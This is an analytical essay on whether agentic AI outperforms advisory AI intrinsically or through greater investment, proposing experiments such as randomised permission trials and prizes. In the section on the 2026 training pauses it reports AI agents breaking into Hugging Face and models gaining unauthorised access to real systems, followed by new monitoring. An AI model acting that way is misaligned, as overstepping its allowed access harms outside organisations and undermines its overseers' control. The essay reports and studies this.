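In AI research, the advantage of one design over another can depend on the scale at which they are compared. Gundlach and colleagues compared the transformer with the LSTM, an older design for language models. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much computing power to reach a fairly easy target for prediction error, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. They estimate that the ratio would have been about 77 with the computing power typical of notable models in 2017, but this is an extrapolation, since their largest model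 had only 29 million parameters. *GATE* notes that the LSTM can still do better on some tasks.

Measured efficiency gains also depend on the baseline. A series of modern models with growing budgets becomes 63% more efficient each year relative to the LSTM, but is always twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer, which means no yearly improvement.

LSTMs may perform worse than transformers partly because researchers have studied them less. Gundlach and colleagues tuned both designs but found very little research on how to scale up LSTMs, while researchers had spent years working this out for transformers. They also mention SGD, a simple training method that researchers long considered inherently worse than another method, Adam, for training transformers. A later study found only a very small difference with the right settings.

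### Early results and later slopes

Measuring the intrinsic part at high investment requires estimating V_N(100) for a technology that has received an investment of only 10. The usual method is to extend its learning curve. In 1936 the engineer Thomas Wright found that the labour needed to build an aircraft fell by 20% with every doubling of the number built, and researchers have since fitted similar curves to many other products.

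Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, tested such forecasts on 51 products. In the simplest version of their model, with experience growing at a steady rate, the variance of the forecast error is:

σ² · (τ + τ²/m)

Here σ measures the random variation in cost from year to year, τ is the length of the forecast in years, and m is the number of yearly changes it is based on. The first term comes from future shocks and the second from uncertainty about the slope. For solar panels, σ is about 0.145 on a logarithmic scale, so a ten-year forecast would typically be wrong by a factor of about 2.2 if it were based on five yearly changes, and about 1.8 if it were based on twenty.

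These figures assume that the slope stays the same, which it often doesn't early on. When American power stations began installing scrubbers to remove sulphur dioxide, the first cost estimates were far too low. Yeh and Rubin report that costs rose by as much as a factor of five as engineers made the equipment reliable, and began to fall only in the 1980s, after a decade of experience. A forecaster who extended the 1970s curve would have dismissed the technology. If Scientist AI follows a similar path, its first products will make the intrinsic advantage of agents look larger than it is.

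The historical record may also overstate how much technologies improve with investment. Lafond and colleagues drew their products from a set that had already improved significantly, so their sample leaves out technologies that received money but did not improve. A funder who applied their average slope to non-agentic AI would probably expect too much improvement.

Researchers also can't easily use learning curves to separate the effect of money from the effect of time. Solar panel prices fell by about 11% a year while cumulative production grew by about 37% a year. That would happen if each doubling of cumulative production cut prices by 23%, but also if prices fell by 11% a year regardless of production, in which case extra orders would not have lowered them. Lafond and colleagues show that the two explanations are easier to separate when production grows unevenly. AI spending has risen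 quickly for years, with computing budgets for notable models growing about fourfold a year, so it offers little of the variation researchers need.

### Bounds on the intrinsic part

One reply is that a precise estimate is unnecessary if every plausible correction points the same way. Scientists never randomly assigned people to smoke, but they could conclude that smoking causes lung cancer because no plausible hidden difference between smokers and non-smokers was large enough to explain the results. Similarly, if an analyst found an intrinsic advantage of +15 and every known bias had made that estimate too small, agents would clearly be better.

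For agentic AI as a whole, counting pretraining as a cost of agents alone makes the intrinsic part look too small, while benchmarks built for agents make it look too large, and nobody knows which effect is bigger. An analyst can still find a range for the intrinsic part by stating some assumptions. In the table, value runs from 0 to 100. As before, V_A(100) is 80 and V_N(10) is 50, while V_N(100) is unknown.

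| Assumption | V_N(100) | Intrinsic part at 100 units |
|---|---|---|
| Value can't exceed 100 | At most 100 | At least −20 |
| More money never makes non-agentic AI worse | At least 50 | At most +30 |
| Agents gain at least as much as non-agentic AI from the extra 90 units, and V_A(10) is 40 | At most 90 | At least −10 |
| Each tenfold increase adds no more value than the last one, and V_N(1) is 30 | At most 70 | At least +10 |

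The first two assumptions are hard to dispute, but they leave a range from −20 to +30, so we can't tell from them which kind is better.

The third assumption is that agents benefit at least as much from extra money as non-agentic systems do. If so, their advantage at a large budget would be at least as big as at a small one, and a small test that agents won would show that they are ahead at larger budgets too. Gwern would accept this assumption, but advocates of non-agentic AI may not, since they think their systems have the most room to improve.

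The fourth assumption gives agents a definite advantage, but is the least safe for a young technology. Yeh and Rubin describe S-shaped learning curves, in which progress is slow at first, then speeds up, then levels off. If non-agentic AI is still on the slow early part, its next tenfold increase in investment could add much more than the last.

We can sometimes bound the effect of investment more tightly by asking a narrower question, such as how much a tool can speed up one task. If a person must do 30 minutes of an hour-long task, Amdahl's law implies that no investment in a tool can make the task more than twice as fast. An agent that made it five times as fast, including all checking, would have an intrinsic advantage in speed, and we could show this without forecasting a learning curve. Someone who disagreed would have to argue that a better tool could reduce the 30 minutes, for example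 by giving answers that need less checking.

A funder can also work with probabilities. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) develops a method for estimating the chance that one technology will outperform another, based on the errors of similar past forecasts. Suppose the best forecast of V_N(100) is 65, with normally distributed errors and a standard deviation of 15. Non-agentic AI then has about a 16% chance of beating the agents' 80. If the investment pays only when non-agentic AI wins, it is worthwhile when the payoff is more than about six times the cost.

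## Which studies could separate the two explanations?

Researchers could narrow the plausible range for V_N(I_A) with five kinds of new experiment, although they can't rerun the past with equal investment. No trial published or announced in 2025 or 2026 seems to match any of these designs in full, but several nearly match parts of them.

### Training one model both ways

In a training trial, two teams start from the same pretrained model and spend the same amount on further training. One team makes an agent, and the other makes an adviser that answers questions, reports its confidence and sets out its evidence so that users can check it quickly. Professionals then use both systems for the same kinds of job, with the system for each job chosen at random. The outcome is the value of the accepted work, minus running costs and the cost of all human time, including checks and repairs.

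The teams should repeat the trial at two budgets, such as $300,000 and $3 million per team. If the agent leads at both and its lead grows, that favours the view that agency is intrinsically more useful. If the adviser catches up at the larger budget, existing advisers probably lag because less has been spent on developing them. Both teams can use RL, so the trial mainly tests the effect of running a model in a loop. A third team could spend the same money on more pretraining instead, which would test the effect of RL.

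Nearly all the money would go on training, since the human part of the study is fairly cheap. If job completion times vary a lot (a standard deviation of 0.7 on a logarithmic scale), detecting a 20% difference takes about 230 jobs per version. With two-hour jobs and professionals paid $60 an hour, wages come to about $55,000 at each budget.

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) usefully measures how much professionals earn per minute of work. Access to an AI model raised this by $0.83 on tasks the study classed as non-agentic. On agentic tasks the estimated gain was only $0.18, and the true gain could easily be zero. But the study didn't compare different kinds of AI, so an AI trained as an agent might have done much better on the agentic tasks.

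The trial should compare the agent with a good non-agentic AI adviser as well as with people working without AI. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (2025) tested a Microsoft agent that sorts e-mails reported as suspicious. The paper attributes 83% of the analysts' productivity gain to the agent putting the queue in a better order, and 17% to their use of its verdicts and explanations. A non-agentic classifier could also order the queue, so without one in the trial, researchers would attribute the benefits of prediction to agency.

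The main risk with this design is that the agent could win because developers know much more about training agents and can buy ready-made environments for training them. The result would then look like an intrinsic advantage.

### What the next dollar buys

A funder can compare how much agents and advisers each improve with additional spending, without having to estimate past investment. Suppose it finds 20 promising projects to improve agents and 20 to improve advisers, each of which has spent about $500,000 so far. It picks ten of each kind at random and doubles their budgets. A year later, it tests all 40 projects on the same jobs and compares the improvement of those it picked with the improvement of the rest.

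The results are easy to misread. In the earlier invented example, agentic AI has received 100 units of investment and non-agentic AI has received 10. A tenfold increase in investment adds 40 to the value of agentic AI and 15 to the value of non-agentic AI.

| Extra investment | Gain for agentic AI | Gain for non-agentic AI |
|---|---|---|
| One more unit for each | 0.17 | 0.62 |
| Twice as much for each | 12.0 | 4.5 |

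One more unit of investment improves non-agentic AI over three times as much as it improves agents, because it adds 10% to non-agentic AI's total and only 1% to the agents'. That is a good reason to fund non-agentic AI. But it would still be 15 points behind if it had 100 units, as the agents do, so its high return per dollar doesn't show that it lags only for lack of money.

The gain from each doubling of funding is more informative. To close the 30-point gap with ten times as much money, non-agentic AI would have to gain about 9 points per doubling. A result near 9 would favour the investment explanation, while 4 or 5 would favour an intrinsic advantage for agency. The main risk is that the gain per doubling changes later, as it did for power-station scrubbers. The sense of agency being tested depends on the projects, though most would probably differ in whether the system runs in a loop.

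### Approval rules

Laws can also provide the treatment. Suppose one country starts requiring a person to approve every refund an agent makes. Researchers could compare the change in cost per case, including the cost of human time, at firms there with the change at similar firms elsewhere. This would test whether letting agents act without approval lowers the cost per case.

Costs would probably rise at first under either explanation, because the firms had organised their work around agents. The following years would be more informative, because the rule would give firms a reason to invest in better advisers, much as fuel prices redirected research on cars. If costs fell back to the level of the firms without the rule, that would favour the investment explanation. If they stayed higher despite several years of investment, that would suggest agency is more useful in itself.

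Existing rules are less suitable. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) discusses Article 22 of the EU's data protection law, on human intervention, and Article 14 of its AI Act, on human oversight. It argues that people can't approve each action when an agent works through a long task, so few regulators are likely to require such approval.

Regulators may also exempt the best agents from approval requirements. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends relaxing these requirements for agents that have proved reliable. The exempt agents would then be better than the rest to begin with, so simply comparing the two groups would exaggerate the value of acting without approval.

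### The training pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic paused parts of their training in 2026, which might seem to offer a natural experiment on training by reward.

| Company | When | What it paused | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Two weeks, announced on 18 August | RL on its latest models intended for deployment | Ended, but the largest planned RL run stayed on hold until 28 August |
| Anthropic | Several weeks up to late August | Higher-risk RL environments for unreleased models | Mostly ended by 31 August, with some environments still paused |
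| OpenAI | 11 days in September | RL and internal use of its frontier models | Ended on 1 October |
| Anthropic | November to at least January | Pretraining of its next model | Still in force on 30 November |

The first pause followed the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company also immediately stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It restored limited code execution fairly quickly. The date of 28 August comes from a later OpenAI post, *Path to Astra*. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the second pause, which came after Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier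 AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* gives the dates of the third.

The three RL pauses were too short to have a measurable effect. If a year of RL raises a model's success rate on a test from 40% to 60% at a steady pace, two weeks of RL add less than 0.8 percentage points. On a test with 500 problems, chance can easily shift a score by 4 points.

The pauses were also partial. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that work on customer products and other research continued, so staff and computing power could move to other work on agents. Neither company announced that it would spend the savings on non-agentic AI.

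Both companies changed how they train agents at the same time. OpenAI added monitoring that uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. *Securing our frontier model training environment* explains that OpenAI had also built offline training environments by the time it resumed in October. Anthropic had already frozen changes to its RL environments for about a month in the spring, found problems in over 10% of them, and moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. The repaired environments may explain an improvement in its next agent, and the loss of engineers may explain a decline.

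The companies paused RL because their agents were capable enough to break into other organisations' systems, so the models most affected were also the strongest. Both companies paused in August, so neither can serve as a comparison for the other.

Anthropic's pretraining delay is longer, but it affects the stage that agents and advisers share. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that the delay will last at least six weeks, and longer if Anthropic is not satisfied with its progress on safety. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wonders whether Anthropic will use the computing power for later training instead. If it does, the delay could increase investment in agents. techtrenches.dev's *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule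 or will see when pretraining starts, so outsiders can't easily check the delay's effect.

The companies could learn a little more by testing saved versions of their models from before and after each pause. But that would measure only what RL adds over a few weeks, and a comparison with advisers would require an equal investment in them.

### Permission to act, with a price

Firms could directly test whether a model is more useful when it acts without approval. They would give every team the same model and tools, and randomize whether the model may act alone or needs a person to approve each step. They would then measure finished work, errors and human time, including any time spent reviewing the work later.

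A pricing method from experimental economics can provide the random draw. Each team's manager states the most they would pay per month, from their own budget, for permission to let the AI act alone. The firm then draws a random price for each manager. A manager who says $60 pays $45 if the price drawn is $45 and doesn't get permission if it is $80. Managers do best by answering honestly, because understating the figure risks missing a price they would have accepted, and overstating it risks paying too much. The firm therefore learns how much each manager values autonomy, not just a lower bound. Among managers who gave the same figure, who gets permission is random.

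If teams with permission finish much more work per hour of human attention, investment in the model can't explain the difference, because every team uses the same model. Investment in the tools around the model still could. To test this, a third group could get a better approval system that includes an automatic checker and groups related steps together. If that removes most of the difference, developers could replace much of autonomy's advantage by spending more on such tools. If a large difference remains, it more likely comes from autonomy itself.

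*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest trial so far, which took place at Alibaba's shopping platform Taobao in August 2024. For 17 days, 302 randomly assigned customer-service workers supervised an agent that handled standardised chats, while another 345 handled every chat themselves. The agent made chats shorter and had little effect on how often customers came back with the same problem, but customers rated the chats it was eligible to handle much lower. Workers could repair technical failures, but they did less well when the system passed them a customer who was already frustrated.

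The agent also improved the chats that workers handled themselves. Workers who supervised it switched away from those chats less often, which suggests that it freed some of their attention. A trial that counted only the agent's own chats would have missed this improvement.

Alibaba's other group had no AI agent, so the experiment measures the effect of the whole system. To isolate the effect of letting the agent send replies itself, the experiment would have needed a third group in which the same AI drafted each reply for a worker to send. *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026) came closer by running the same language model on social-science research with and without points where a person decides whether to continue. The version with human decisions did substantially better. But that version also used fixed statistical programs, while the other had the model write its own code,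 so the human decisions may not be the reason.

Requiring approval may also restrain an agent less than expected. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) randomly assigned people to different ways of controlling an agent. Those who had to approve actions as they came up allowed 96 of 238 actions (40%) that went beyond the task. If employees approve steps this readily, the two groups in a workplace trial would differ less than the researchers intended.

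The biggest danger is that a short trial will miss rare accidents. If 3,000 tasks pass without a serious accident, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000. At $50,000 per accident, accidents could cost up to $50 per task, which could outweigh the time saved.

### Paying for a catch-up

A government could also offer prizes for non-agentic systems that catch up with agents. It would list ten tasks on which agents lead, such as reviewing literature or fixing software faults, and choose five at random. For each of the five, it would offer $20 million for a non-agentic system that matched the best agent at the same total cost, including human time. After three years, it would compare how much the gap had narrowed on the five tasks with prizes and the five without.

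Before the competition, people on both sides would register forecasts. Suppose a supporter of the investment explanation gives a 60% chance that the prizes will close at least half the gap, and a supporter of the intrinsic-advantage explanation gives 10%. An observer who starts with even odds would move to 86% for the investment explanation if they do, but only down to 31% if they don't. Failure would be less informative because even the supporter of the investment explanation gave it a 40% chance.

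Cheating would be hardest to prevent in this design. An entrant could put a model in a loop, have simple software carry out the model's instructions, and call the result non-agentic. The organisers would need strict rules about who or what chooses each step.

LawZero's funding from Canada and Germany is already a large payment of this kind, but it supports one organisation's design and has no comparison group. Forecasters could still register predictions, at almost no cost, before LawZero demonstrates its first products.

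### Which to run first

The table ranks the study designs by how much we would probably learn from each relative to its cost. The costs are rough guesses and leave out wages that firms would pay anyway.

| Rank | Design | Sense of agency tested | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Randomised permission to act | Acts without approval | $1–2 million |
| 2 | Training trial | Runs in a loop, and trained by reward if there is a third version | $7–10 million |
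| 3 | Grants that double budgets | Mostly runs in a loop | $10 million |
| 4 | Prizes with registered forecasts | Runs in a loop and acts without approval, together | $100 million or more |
| 5 | Outside shocks | Acts without approval (approval rules) or trained by reward (pauses) | Under $500,000 |

The trial of randomised permission comes first because firms could start it now. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Conditional Access Optimization Agent* (2025), another trial of a Microsoft agent, lists how agents' autonomy and human oversight interact as a subject for future research. But a permission trial can't show how much advisers would improve with more funding. The training trial is the cheapest way to start finding out, and the grants would then show whether its result holds for more than one pair of teams.

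Prizes would come closest to measuring V_N(I_A), but they cost at least ten times as much as the smaller trials, so it makes sense to wait for the results of those trials. Studies of outside shocks rank last despite their low cost, because we would learn almost nothing from the 2026 pauses. They would rank near the top if a lasting approval rule began at different times in otherwise similar places.
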